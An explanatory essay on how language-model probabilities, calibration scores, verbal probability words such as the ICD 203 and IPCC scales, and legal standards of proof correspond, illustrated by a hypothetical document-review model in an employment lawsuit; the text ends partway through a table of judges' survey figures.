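# Mapping model probabilities onto verbal and legal standards of certainty

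## Probabilities, hedging words and standards of proof

People mostly express certainty in words. A doctor calls a diagnosis "likely", and a criminal court convicts only when the prosecution has proved guilt "beyond a reasonable doubt". A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, computes with probabilities (numbers between 0 and 1) but usually answers in the same words people use. Mapping its probabilities onto words and legal standards requires finding out which numbers, if any, those words and standards correspond to, and whether a model that writes "likely" bases the word on a sound probability.

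A probability word is a word or phrase that states how likely something is, such as "unlikely" or "almost certain". Intelligence analysts call these "words of estimative probability". A hedge is any wording that weakens or qualifies a claim, including probability words and phrases such as "I think".

### Where a language model carries a probability

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text to predict the next token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given some text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. To get the probability of a whole answer, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, multiply together the probabilities at each step:

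$$P(\text{answer}) = q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_T$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $q_1$ is the probability the model gave to the first token after reading the question, and each later $q$ is the probability of the next token given the question and the tokens already written. If a three-token answer has probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, their product is 0.68. Longer answers tend to have lower products because they multiply more factors, so researchers often take the $T$-th root to compare answers of different lengths. Here the root is 0.88, so either 0.68 or 0.88 could be used as the model's confidence in this answer.

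A deeper difficulty is that these are probabilities of wording. Asked for the capital of Germany, a model may divide its probability between "Berlin" and "It's Berlin", and neither figure is the probability that Berlin is correct. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, adds that token probabilities reflect how plausible a text is given the training data, which may have little to do with the task. The problem shrinks when the answer is a single token. If a model answering a yes-or-no question puts 0.85 on "Yes" and 0.15 on "No", one can at least ask whether the 0.85 behaves like a probability that "Yes" is right. Another method is to ask the model the same question many times and count how often its answers match; 17 matching answers out of 20 also give 0.85. Both figures measure the model's internal confidence, independently of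 what it writes about its own certainty.

A model can also express confidence in the answer itself, by writing "I am 85% sure" or "she probably sent it". This is called verbalised confidence, and it is normally the only indication of confidence that a user sees. But "85%" is a run of predicted tokens, and nothing in the mechanism forces it to equal the internal probability. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated statements, or the reverse. Researchers disagree about which is the better guide. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists studies that reach different conclusions, and reports that which one does better can depend on the method of measurement, even when the answers stay the same.

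### Calibration and how to score it

The usual test of such a number is calibration, meaning agreement between stated probability and observed frequency. If a model assigns 80% to each of ten claims and eight turn out to be true, it is calibrated on those ten. If only six are true, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Calibration is a property of the group, so it can't identify which claims will be false. Ten claims are also too few to assess calibration reliably. If the claims are independent and the model is perfectly calibrated, exactly eight will be true only about 30% of the time, and six or fewer about 12% of the time.

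The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the average squared gap between probability and outcome over $N$ claims:

$$BS = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score is the average of $(\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$ over all claims, where $\hat{p}_i$ is the stated probability of claim $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. If a model gives ten claims a probability of 0.8 each and eight are true, each true claim adds $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$ to the sum and each false one adds $(0.8-0)^2 = 0.64$, so the score is $(8 \times 0.04 + 2 \times 0.64)/10 = 0.16$. If only six are true, the score is 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 0.5 every time.

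Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the claims into $M$ bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to five claims, four of which are true, and 0.6 to another five, two of which are true. The gaps between the assigned probability and the share of true claims are 0.1 and 0.2. Each bin holds half the claims, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of the two gaps, 0.15. The result depends partly on where the analyst draws the bins.

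The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. In the earlier example, eight of the ten claims are true. Model A gives all ten a probability of 0.8, for an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.16. Model B gives 0.95 to the eight true claims and 0.2 to the two false ones. Its ECE is worse, at 0.08, but its Brier score is better, at 0.01, and it is much more useful for deciding which claims to rely on. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy has no calibration error but does not separate true claims from false ones, an ability called discrimination. Pollanen (2026) proves in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, a study of the tools that US courts use to predict violence by defendants awaiting trial, that rescaling scores without changing their order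 does not change discrimination.

Another advantage of the Brier score is that it penalizes exaggeration. If a claim has a true probability $p$ and the model states $c$, the expected penalty is $(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, which is smallest when $c = p$. For a claim with a true probability of 0.85, the expected penalty is 0.128 if the model states 0.85 and 0.147 if it states 0.99. The term $p(1-p)$ reflects uncertainty that remains whatever probability the model states, so scores from an easy test and a hard one are not comparable.

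Models perform unevenly on these measures. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 frontier models to state their confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best Brier score, 0.103. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several did worse than a calibrated random guesser. Wang and colleagues found that three small open models answering mathematics questions stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses, and that the figures clustered at a few high values even when the answers were wrong. After they trained one of the three with a reward for calibration, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

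Buyers can rarely look up how well a model is calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them. They also note that training a raw text predictor to be an assistant tends to worsen its calibration even as it improves accuracy.

### The standards of proof

A standard of proof is how convinced a court must be before it finds a fact proved. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a case about committing a man to a mental hospital against his will, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that such standards divide the risk of error between the two sides and indicate how much weight society gives to the decision. Raising the standard protects the person accused but causes more well-founded claims to fail.

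Probable cause is the lowest of the standards relevant here. It governs whether police may search or arrest, and grand juries apply it when deciding whether to indict. For a search, the U.S. Supreme Court in *Florida v. Harris* (2013) required only a "fair probability" of finding contraband or evidence of a crime, and declined to reduce the test to a number.

Preponderance of the evidence is the standard of proof in most civil lawsuits. Under *1.6 Burden of Proof*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit (the federal appeals court for the western states), the jury must find the claim "more probably true than not true". The two sides share the risk of error about equally. The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025) that this is the usual civil standard, and that courts apply a higher one only where a statute or the Constitution requires it or in certain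 other cases.

Clear and convincing evidence is a standard for civil cases where more than money is at stake. Some states require it for allegations of fraud, and the Supreme Court has imposed versions of it for deportation and for stripping a person of citizenship. In *Addington* the Court chose this middle standard for involuntary commitment. To meet it under the Ninth Circuit's *1.7 Burden of Proof*, the evidence must leave jurors with a firm belief that the claim is "highly probable".

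Proof beyond a reasonable doubt is the standard for criminal conviction, and it places almost all the risk of error on society. The Ninth Circuit's *6.5 Reasonable Doubt* requires jurors to be "firmly convinced" of guilt, but does not require proof beyond all possible doubt. A doubt based purely on speculation does not count as reasonable.

According to a case report in the Law Gazette, a magazine for solicitors, English common law recognises only two standards of proof: the balance of probabilities (more likely than not) and beyond reasonable doubt.

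None of these definitions contains a number. "More probably true than not true" comes closest because it naturally means any probability above 0.5. Pollanen uses it as a benchmark in that sense, but calls the comparison an analogy. The definitions of the higher standards only explain words with other words. The justices in *Addington* doubted how well jurors understand the differences between the standards, but had no direct studies to consult. Researchers have since surveyed judges and jurors to get figures for the standards. When someone does attach a number to a standard, it is a threshold, and the decision-maker acts if the probability is at or above it.

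### From a model's number to a court's finding

Suppose a company sues a former employee over a leak, and the case turns on one email from an account that several people could use. The employee denies sending it. The company's lawyers run the correspondence through a document-review model, a language model set up to read and sort evidence. The model gives a probability of 0.85 that the employee sent the email, but its report to the court uses a verbal hedge instead of the number.

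That sentence helps the court only if four links all hold:

1. The model's probability is sound.
2. The word it chooses fits that probability.
3. The reader takes the word as meant.
4. The court compares the result with the right threshold.

The model's probability may itself be unsound. The lawyers might test the model on old emails whose senders are known and find that only 60% of the attributions it rates at 0.85 are correct. A court relying on the model would then believe it ran a 15% risk of blaming the wrong person when the risk was 40%. The employee would still be the more likely sender, but hardly a "highly probable" one. This kind of check needs cases with known answers. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly about a drug-detection dog in *Florida v. Harris*. It preferred the dog's record in controlled tests, where the testers know where the drugs are, to its record on the road, where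 officers usually don't search cars the dog doesn't alert to.

If the 0.85 is sound but the model writes that the employee "almost certainly" sent the email, the wording hides a chance of error of about one in seven. "May have sent" understates the probability and could lead the court to set aside evidence that deserved real weight.

Readers can misunderstand even a well-chosen probability word. If the model writes "likely" for 0.85 and the judge takes it to mean slightly better than even, the judge undervalues the evidence although the model has made no mistake. Official lexicons, published tables that assign numbers to probability words, are meant to prevent this, but they work only if writer and reader use the same table. The intelligence analyst Sherman Kent proposed an early lexicon in 1964.

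Finally, suppose the judge recovers exactly 0.85. That is well above the lawsuit's standard of more likely than not. If prosecutors then charge the employee with a crime over the same email, 0.85 means naming the wrong person in about 15 of every 100 such cases, which is hard to reconcile with being firmly convinced. A court would convict on too little proof if it reused the civil finding, and would deny the company a claim it had proved if it required near certainty in the lawsuit. The threshold applies to the court's own conclusion, not the model's output. Under the Ninth Circuit's civil instruction, jurors must weigh all the evidence, whichever side presented it, and an alibi that the model never saw could change the probability substantially.

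Errors at different links can also cancel. If a model gives 0.85 where 0.6 would be right, and this is reported as "likely" to a judge who takes the word to mean 0.6, the court gets the correct figure by luck. A judge who read the word differently would get the wrong one. So a correct verdict in one case is weak evidence that each link is accurate, and researchers have to test the links separately, which is difficult. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that scoring a model's stated confidence against the right answers does not separate whether the model has a usable internal signal of its own uncertainty from whether its words convey that signal accurately.

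## Choosing numbers for probability words

A lexicon should give writers a word for a number and let readers recover the same number from that word. Sherman Kent came to this problem through his work on the Board of National Estimates, which reviewed intelligence forecasts for senior US officials. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he recalled an estimate from March 1951 that described an attack on Yugoslavia that year as "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant when they agreed to the wording. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20.

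Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, set out to fix the vocabulary. They first listed 11 phrases that seemed to express different degrees of probability and attached odds to each. Kent came to think this was the wrong end to start from. Intelligence evidence was too poor to support 11 separate levels, and readers would not have noticed the distinctions anyway. So they started again from the numbers, with five bands:

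| Kent's phrase | Probability | Give or take about | Resulting range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points | 2–12% |

The bands leave gaps, for example between 12% and 20%. Kent allowed synonyms, so "likely" and "we believe" both counted as "probable", but he warned against combining them. If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, then "we believe it is likely" ought to mean 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, which no writer intends. He reserved "possible" for things that are neither certain nor impossible and whose odds the analyst cannot estimate, and he banned modifiers such as "serious" before it.

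Some colleagues resisted, and Kent called them "poets" and his own side "mathematicians". One poet accused him of giving language a bogus precision by artificial definition. The poets wanted to keep phrases such as "may well" and "distinctly possible", arguing that the evidence often could not support a word as definite as "probably". Kent answered that those phrases suggest odds anyway, while letting the writer avoid responsibility for them. He conceded that many readers are poets too and will miss the exact meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word. The CIA's editors later wrote in an introduction to Kent's essay that his efforts to quantify such judgments "did not prevail".

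A survey printed alongside the essay suggests he was right about some words but faced difficulty with others. For *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark collected odds for 41 expressions, in steps of ten, from 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. Sixteen expressions met Wark's test for consensus, which required at least 70% of answers to fall within ten points of the most common one. "Probably" did well, with 90% of analysts within ten points of 75. "Serious possibility" failed because the analysts' answers had two peaks, and only 49% lay within ten points of the more popular one. Policy officers, who read the estimates, also tended to give lower numbers for the same words than the analysts who wrote them.

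### Two official scales

The US intelligence agencies eventually adopted a numerical table. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them, set it out in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has its own table. The version shown here comes from *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010).

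| US intelligence (ICD 203) | Range | Climate panel (IPCC) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

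The document-review model's 0.85 is "very likely" on the intelligence scale (ICD 203), only "likely" on the climate scale (IPCC), and "probable" on Kent's table. If the model's report followed ICD 203, a judge who correctly looked up "very likely" on the IPCC scale would wrongly conclude that the probability was at least 0.90. If the report followed the IPCC scale and the judge used ICD 203, the judge would take "likely" to mean at most 0.80, which is also wrong.

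The scales also differ in whether their ranges overlap. The ICD 203 ranges meet only at their edges, so almost every probability has one word. The IPCC ranges are nested. "Likely" means anything from about 66% to 100%, so a probability of 0.95 is both "likely" and "very likely". Mastrandrea and colleagues call the boundaries "fuzzy", so calling a probability of 0.65 "likely" would not clearly break the rule. Nesting suits a scientist who can defend only a lower bound. In ordinary conversation, though, people expect a speaker to use the strongest word that fits, so a reader who sees "likely" will tend to assume that the probability is below 90%, where "very likely" begins.

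### Measuring what a word means

Committees wrote both scales, whereas psychologists have tried to measure what people already mean by probability words. The simplest method is to ask people for one number per word, as the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski did in an online quiz that 5,174 people took. According to Thimons's (2026) analysis in *Tidy Tuesday*, the median answer for "likely" was 75%, and the middle 80% of answers ran from 60% to 85%. For "realistic possibility", the median was 60%, and the middle 80% ran from 25% to 80%. The respondents chose to take part, and most were native English speakers from Britain or North America, so they were probably more comfortable with such questions than the general public.

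A probability word can be vague even to one person, and a single number doesn't show that. Researchers can measure this vagueness by asking for the lowest and highest probability the word could cover. *A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) describes an experiment in which the typical person's range was about 10 percentage points wide for "almost certain" and more than 50 wide for "possible". In another experiment, 20 people described 11 probabilities, shown as segments of a spinning wheel, and used 111 different phrases between them.

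Membership functions give more detail than a range. Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986), in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, proposed scoring every probability from 0 to 1 by how well a word describes it. A score of 0 means the word does not apply at all and 1 means it applies perfectly. They obtained the scores by showing people two probabilities at a time and asking which one the word described better, and by how much. A cheaper method is to ask a person for a minimum, a best estimate and a maximum, and draw straight lines between them. Take a reader for whom "likely" runs from 0.60 to 0.90 with a best value of 0.75, and "very likely" runs from 0.75 to 1.00 with a best value of 0.90:

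| Probability | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for "likely" | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score for "very likely" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

At a probability of 0.85, "very likely" scores 0.67 and "likely" scores 0.33, so "very likely" is the better word for this reader, though "likely" would not be wrong. The two lines cross at 0.825, where a lexicon made for this reader would put the boundary between the words. The scores are not probabilities, so they don't have to add up to 1.

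If $\mu(p)$ is the score of probability $p$, the centre $W$ of a word's meaning is the average probability weighted by the scores, and its spread $V^2$ works like a variance:

$$W = \frac{\int_0^1 p\,\mu(p)\,dp}{\int_0^1 \mu(p)\,dp} \qquad V^2 = \frac{\int_0^1 (p-W)^2\,\mu(p)\,dp}{\int_0^1 \mu(p)\,dp}$$

For this reader, the centre of "likely" is 0.75 and that of "very likely" is 0.88. The centre of "very likely" is slightly below the word's best value because the function extends further below that value than above it. The square root of the spread for "likely" is about 0.06. To build a lexicon for a group, researchers average the members' scores at each probability and put the boundaries where the averaged curves for neighbouring words cross. Averaging flattens the curves. If a second reader puts the best value of "likely" at 0.70, with a range from 0.55 to 0.85, the averaged score never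 gets above 0.83, because no probability gets the top score from both readers.

Such scores predict other behaviour, which Wallsten and Budescu take as evidence that people don't make them up to satisfy the experimenter. In one task, people had to say quickly which of two probabilities was larger, with some probabilities given in words and others in numbers. A model using their membership functions predicted their reaction times 70% better than the same model without those functions. The scores were also broadly consistent with how much people bid for lotteries whose odds a forecaster had described in words.

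The method used to match numbers to words seems to matter less than one would expect. In *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz (1989) studied 18 expressions by asking people for the best number for each expression, the range of numbers acceptable for it, and the words acceptable for a given number. The results were highly consistent. They also found that "probable" and "likely" have the same quantitative meaning, which supports ODNI's decision to treat them as synonyms.

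### Where people agree and where they don't

The best evidence that a common lexicon is feasible comes from *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990), which compiled average meanings from 20 studies of 52 expressions. The respondents included students, physicians and science writers, and the questions differed in format and context. Even so, the averages for most expressions varied only modestly between studies, and meanings had been stable over 20 years. The meaning of "likely" has been stable for even longer. The most common answer among Wark's analysts in the 1960s was 70%, and the median in Kucharski's quiz was 75%.

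These figures are averages, but a court has one judge or a dozen jurors. Two populations can have the same average for "likely" while individuals within each differ by 25 points. A lexicon that matches the average can therefore still misrepresent what a word means to a particular judge or juror.

Mosteller and Youtz also found a rule for modified words. Adding "very" halves the distance to the nearer end of the scale. If "likely" means 70%, it is 30 points from certainty, so "very likely" should be 15 points from it, at 85%. Negating a word also halves that distance but measures it from the opposite end, so "unlikely" should be at 15%. Kucharski's quiz, taken decades later, allows a rough check. Respondents put "probable" at 71.4% on average, which implies 14.3% for "improbable", and they gave 13.4%. They put "unlikely" at 19%, which implies 9.5% for "highly unlikely", and they gave 9.2%.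 The rule is less accurate for "unlikely" itself, where it implies 13.7% rather than 19%.

The rule makes negative words stronger than their positive partners. It puts "likely" at 70% and "unlikely" at 15%, whereas a mirror image would put "unlikely" at 30%. Reagan and colleagues found the same asymmetry, except in phrases using "chance". Kent had already noticed that calling a 30% chance "unlikely" would sound more dismissive than the analyst intended. The official scales don't reflect this asymmetry. In ICD 203, "unlikely" mirrors "likely" and covers 20% to 45%, but the median answer for "unlikely" in Kucharski's quiz was 20%, and nine in ten people put it at 30% or below. An analyst who follows the directive and calls a 40% chance "unlikely" will probably mislead anyone who hasn't seen the table.

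"Possible" was the exception in Mosteller and Youtz's synthesis, with distinctly different meanings for different people. Kent's explanation is that some people use it for any probability above zero, and others for a low probability, somewhere below 40%. Survey answers can then cluster around two values, and their average describes neither group. In Wark's results, the most common answer for "possibly" was 50%, but he recorded a range as its midpoint, so someone who meant "anywhere from 10 to 90" was counted as 50. A lexicon should either leave the word out or follow Kent and give it no number.

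Context changes the meaning of all these words. Readers tend to assign a higher probability to the same word when the outcome is severe. Bonnefon (2006) attributes this to politeness. People use words such as "possibly" to soften bad news as well as to express doubt, and listeners correct for the softening. A patient who hears that deafness is "possible" may suspect that the doctor is being tactful. Someone reading that a named employee "possibly" sent a damaging email could make the same correction, even though the software that wrote the sentence did not use the word to soften the news.

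Readers also adjust for the base rate, which is how common an event is in general. They usually take "likely" to mean a higher probability for a common event than for a rare one. In the email case, this could count the same evidence twice. If the employee wrote most of the messages from the shared account, the model's 0.85 may already reflect that fact, and a judge who also knows it may read the word as meaning a higher probability still. Even weather forecasters, who are trained to attach particular numbers to particular phrases, translate those phrases differently in different contexts.

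Mosteller and Youtz describe the effects of context as mild, and Wark found that the most common answers for a word differed by no more than ten points whether it appeared alone or in a sentence. Wark thought his comparison inconclusive because he tested most words in only one sentence. Both findings also concern typical answers, which can stay the same even if context greatly changes the answers of the readers with the most at stake.

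### Whether readers follow an official scale

Official definitions of probability words can override ordinary usage only if readers consult them. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested this with sentences from IPCC reports. In a nationally representative survey published in 2012, people's best estimates fell within the official range 21% of the time when they had no guide, 19% when they could consult a table of the definitions, and 30% when the sentence itself included the numbers. On average they took "likely" to mean 54%, well under the IPCC's minimum of 66%. In a later study in several countries, participants who had a link to the table opened it about one time in eight. Their answers also varied with their politics and their beliefs about climate change, so some of the disagreement was probably about the science rather than the word.

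Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, in *Verbal probabilities*, repeated the test in 2019 with the ICD 203 scale and 924 members of the public, more than half of them Australian. Each person read eight sentences from US intelligence reports and gave the minimum, best and maximum probability that the authors meant. One group saw only the words. Another could click on a link to the table. A third could hover over the word to see its range, and the fourth saw the range in brackets beside the word. The main measure was the overlap between a participant's range, from $L_1$ to $U_1$, and the official one, from $L_2$ to $U_2$:

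$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\min(U_1, U_2) - \max(L_1, L_2)}{\max(U_1, U_2) - \min(L_1, L_2)}$$

If a participant thinks "very unlikely" means 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 percentage points out of a combined span of 19, an overlap of 53%. Ranges that don't touch get a negative score.

| What participants saw | Average overlap with official range | Best estimates inside official range |
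|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Range shown on hovering | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The 66% and 32% measure how far participants' ranges overlapped with the official ones, not the share of people who understood the word. Overlap is a strict test. Someone who takes "very likely" to mean 83–87% is entirely inside the official 80–95% but scores only 27%, because their range is narrower. Best estimates are closer to what most people would call understanding, and on that measure participants did fairly well with the words alone. Printing the range in brackets still helped a great deal, although nearly one in five best estimates fell outside it. The link and the hover text did little, mainly because only about half the participants used them, and those who opened the table did so for about two sentences out of eight.

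Wintle and colleagues found much better agreement than Budescu had. They suggest that the IPCC's overlapping ranges confuse people, and the different subject matter may also have played a part. The IPCC scale is also stricter at the top, so a reader who takes "very likely" to mean 85% is within the ICD 203 range but below the IPCC's.

Another remedy is to base the ranges on how people already use the words, instead of trying to change how readers interpret them. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) did this in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* and found that the resulting lexicon communicated climate findings more effectively than the IPCC's. They based their intelligence lexicon on a small group of Canadian analysts, whose usage did not match the official tables. Wintle and colleagues built a lexicon from the public's answers and found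 it reasonably close to ICD 203.

Such a lexicon is weak at the extremes because averaging pulls answers towards the middle. "Almost certain" ends up covering probabilities that would be alarmingly low for aircraft safety. Writers who have to distinguish 95% from 99.9% need a number or a reserved phrase that readers must learn.

For a single probability like the model's 0.85, ICD 203 seems better than the IPCC scale. It places 0.85 in "very likely", a 15-point band, whereas the IPCC's "likely" spans 34 points. ICD 203's "very likely" is also close to how the halving rule predicts people will interpret the phrase. Its treatment of "unlikely" is a reason to print the range alongside the words. Language models won't necessarily interpret these words according to either table unless someone instructs them to.

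### Likelihood and confidence in the evidence

Probability words describe how likely something is, whereas what intelligence analysts call analytic confidence describes how good the evidence is. If the lawyers knew who wrote 20 earlier emails from the shared account, and the employee wrote 17 of them, they could put the probability that the employee wrote the disputed email at 0.85, given no other evidence. The figure would be the same if the employee had written 170 of 200 emails. If three more emails then turned up, all by someone else, the first estimate would drop to 17 out of 23, or 0.74, but the second only to 170 out of 203, or 0.84. The second 0.85 therefore deserves more confidence, because new evidence would change it less.

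ODNI requires analysts to explain both the degree of likelihood and their level of confidence. Confidence depends on the quantity and quality of the sources and on how well the analyst understands the topic. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because this can confuse readers. In "We have high confidence that the employee very likely sent it", for example, a reader can't tell whether "high confidence" is meant to raise the probability that "very likely" expresses.

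The National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff, lists the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes among the estimates that used confidence language without explaining it. Congress responded to the 2002 estimate in 2004 by ordering reviews of how well analysts express uncertainty, and the 2007 version of ICD 203 required analysts to state the basis for their confidence.

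The IPCC rates confidence separately from likelihood. Its authors rate confidence from "very low" to "very high" based on how robust the evidence is and how far it agrees. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading this rating as a probability, and they tell authors not to write "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. Authors are supposed to use a likelihood word only when confidence is high or very high, so "likely" in an IPCC report implies strong support from the evidence, which "likely" in an intelligence report does not. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?*, notes criticism that authors applied the framework inconsistently and that the differences between its scales remain unclear.

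In work on language models, "confidence" usually means the model's probability that its answer is right, which an intelligence analyst would call likelihood. A reader can't tell from the document-review model's 0.85 alone whether it is based on hundreds of emails or on one phrase.

### Words or numbers

Heard (2019), reviewing *War and Chance* by the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, restated the poets' case as the belief that conveying uncertain judgments takes the full resources of English. Wallsten and Budescu give this case a theoretical basis. They distinguish the precision of the event, of the uncertainty about it, and of the language, and argue that each limits the next. "A 70% chance that noon will be warm" sounds odd because "warm" is too vague to support so precise a number. Where the evidence is vague, a vague word may be more honest, and a number may suggest a calculation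 that nobody made. Words can also convey which part of a range the speaker favours.

Probability words can also direct attention to success or failure, which is not always useful. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a treatment with "some possibility" of working as endorsed one whose success was "quite uncertain", although other people had assigned the two phrases the same probability. The first phrase makes readers think about success, while the second makes them think about failure. Lawyers on opposite sides could therefore describe the same 0.85 accurately and leave different impressions. Using numbers doesn't entirely remove this problem, since a 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest giving both figures, which is easy to do with numbers.

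Experiments have repeatedly found that people on average prefer to express uncertainty in words but receive it in numbers, so preferences don't settle the question. Writers find words easier to produce, and perhaps safer, since it is hard to prove a "may well" wrong. An intelligence practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief, a national-security news outlet, called the seven-point scale restrictive and complained about debates over whether something was "likely" or "very likely". The writer thought it would have been enough for the customer to know that it was likely and "more than probable". ICD 203 puts "likely" and "probable" at the same level, so a customer using the official table could not interpret that distinction.

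Resistance to numbers can fade, as it did in a Canadian intelligence unit that added them to its reports between 2004 and 2011, in the form "very unlikely (1/10)". The unit's head, Alan Barnes, reported that analysts objected at first, partly because percentages might look scientifically measured, but got used to them and paid more attention to their own judgments. A writer who cannot defend 85% can avoid false precision by writing "75–90%", which is at least as honest as "likely" and much harder to misunderstand. The IPCC's guidance recommends a numerical range over its own vocabulary whenever there is enough information to give one.

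The case for numbers is even stronger when the estimate comes from a language model. Kent's analysts had to invent a figure, but the document-review model already has one, and turning 0.85 into "very likely" can only lose information. The word may still help a reader who is uneasy with percentages, and in Wintle and colleagues' experiment, readers with better number skills followed the official ranges more closely. Printing both, as in "very likely (80–95%)", keeps the word and limits how much information is lost.

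Assigning numbers to probability words also lets readers check a writer's calibration. If the model labels 100 attributions "very likely" and 85 prove correct, it is well calibrated under ICD 203 but overconfident under the IPCC scale. Readers can't tell which judgment applies unless the writer states what the words mean.

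## Choosing numbers for legal standards

Standards of proof have no official table like those for probability words, and courts generally refuse to put numbers on them, so researchers have tried to. Some ask judges and jurors for a percentage, some test how mock jurors' votes change with the definition of the standard, and others calculate a threshold from the harm wrong verdicts do. For proof beyond a reasonable doubt, judges' answers average about 90%, close to the result of the best-known calculation. Jurors' answers are mostly lower and vary much more.

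### What judges answer

The sociologist Rita Simon posted a questionnaire to 1,200 state and federal trial judges in the late 1960s, and about a third replied. She asked them to translate "beyond a reasonable doubt" into a probability, on a scale from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. Simon and Mahan (1971), in *Quantifying Burdens of Proof*, report an average of 8.9, but of the 347 judges who gave a figure, 106 chose 10 and 108 chose 8 or lower. For preponderance of the evidence the average was 6.1, but more than half the judges chose 5.5, the first step above even odds.

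Jack Weinstein, a federal trial judge in New York, polled the ten judges of his district and printed their answers in *United States v. Fatico* (1978). Of the nine who gave a figure for reasonable doubt, four said 85%, two said 90%, and the others said 76%, 80% and 95%. One judge put "clear, unequivocal and convincing" evidence, a variant of the intermediate standard, at 90% and reasonable doubt at 85%, although the law treats reasonable doubt as the stricter standard.

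*Burdens of Proof* (McCauliff, 1982) reports a much larger survey modeled on Weinstein's poll. In 1981 McCauliff asked all federal trial and appeal judges and the justices of the Supreme Court how much certainty, from 0 to 100%, each of nine legal phrases required. She received 195 completed questionnaires but does not say how many she sent, so the response rate is unknown. The average for proof beyond a reasonable doubt was 90%, and 21 of the 171 judges who put a figure on it said 100%. One of them argued that such proof leaves no reasonable doubt, so the figure has to be 100%. That answers a different question, because a jury can have no reasonable doubt and still be wrong some of the time. Weinstein pointed out that if courts literally required certainty, they would acquit everyone.

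Seltzer, Canan and colleagues (2016), in *Legal Standards by the Numbers*, surveyed 124 judges, all but three from state courts, at training conferences between 2007 and 2012. They asked "What level of certainty must you have" to find that the evidence met each of six standards, and the judges answered in five-point steps. Almost everyone present filled in the form, so refusals had little effect on the result. But the survey covered only judges who attended the courses, and the researchers call them a convenience sample.

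The table gives average answers as percentages, except in the *Fatico* row, which gives the range. The figures in brackets are standard deviations, which measure how far answers typically lie from the average. Seltzer and colleagues calculated the standard deviations for the two earlier surveys from the published answers.

| Survey | Who answered | Probable cause | Preponderance | Clear and convincing | Beyond a reasonable doubt |
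|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Mahan | About 350 judges | – | 61 (11) | – | 89 (11) |
| Simon and Mahan | 69 jurors | – | 77 | – | 79 |
| Simon and Mahan | 88 students | – | 76 | – | 89 |
| *Fatico* | 10 judges | – | 50–51 | 60–75 | 76–95 |
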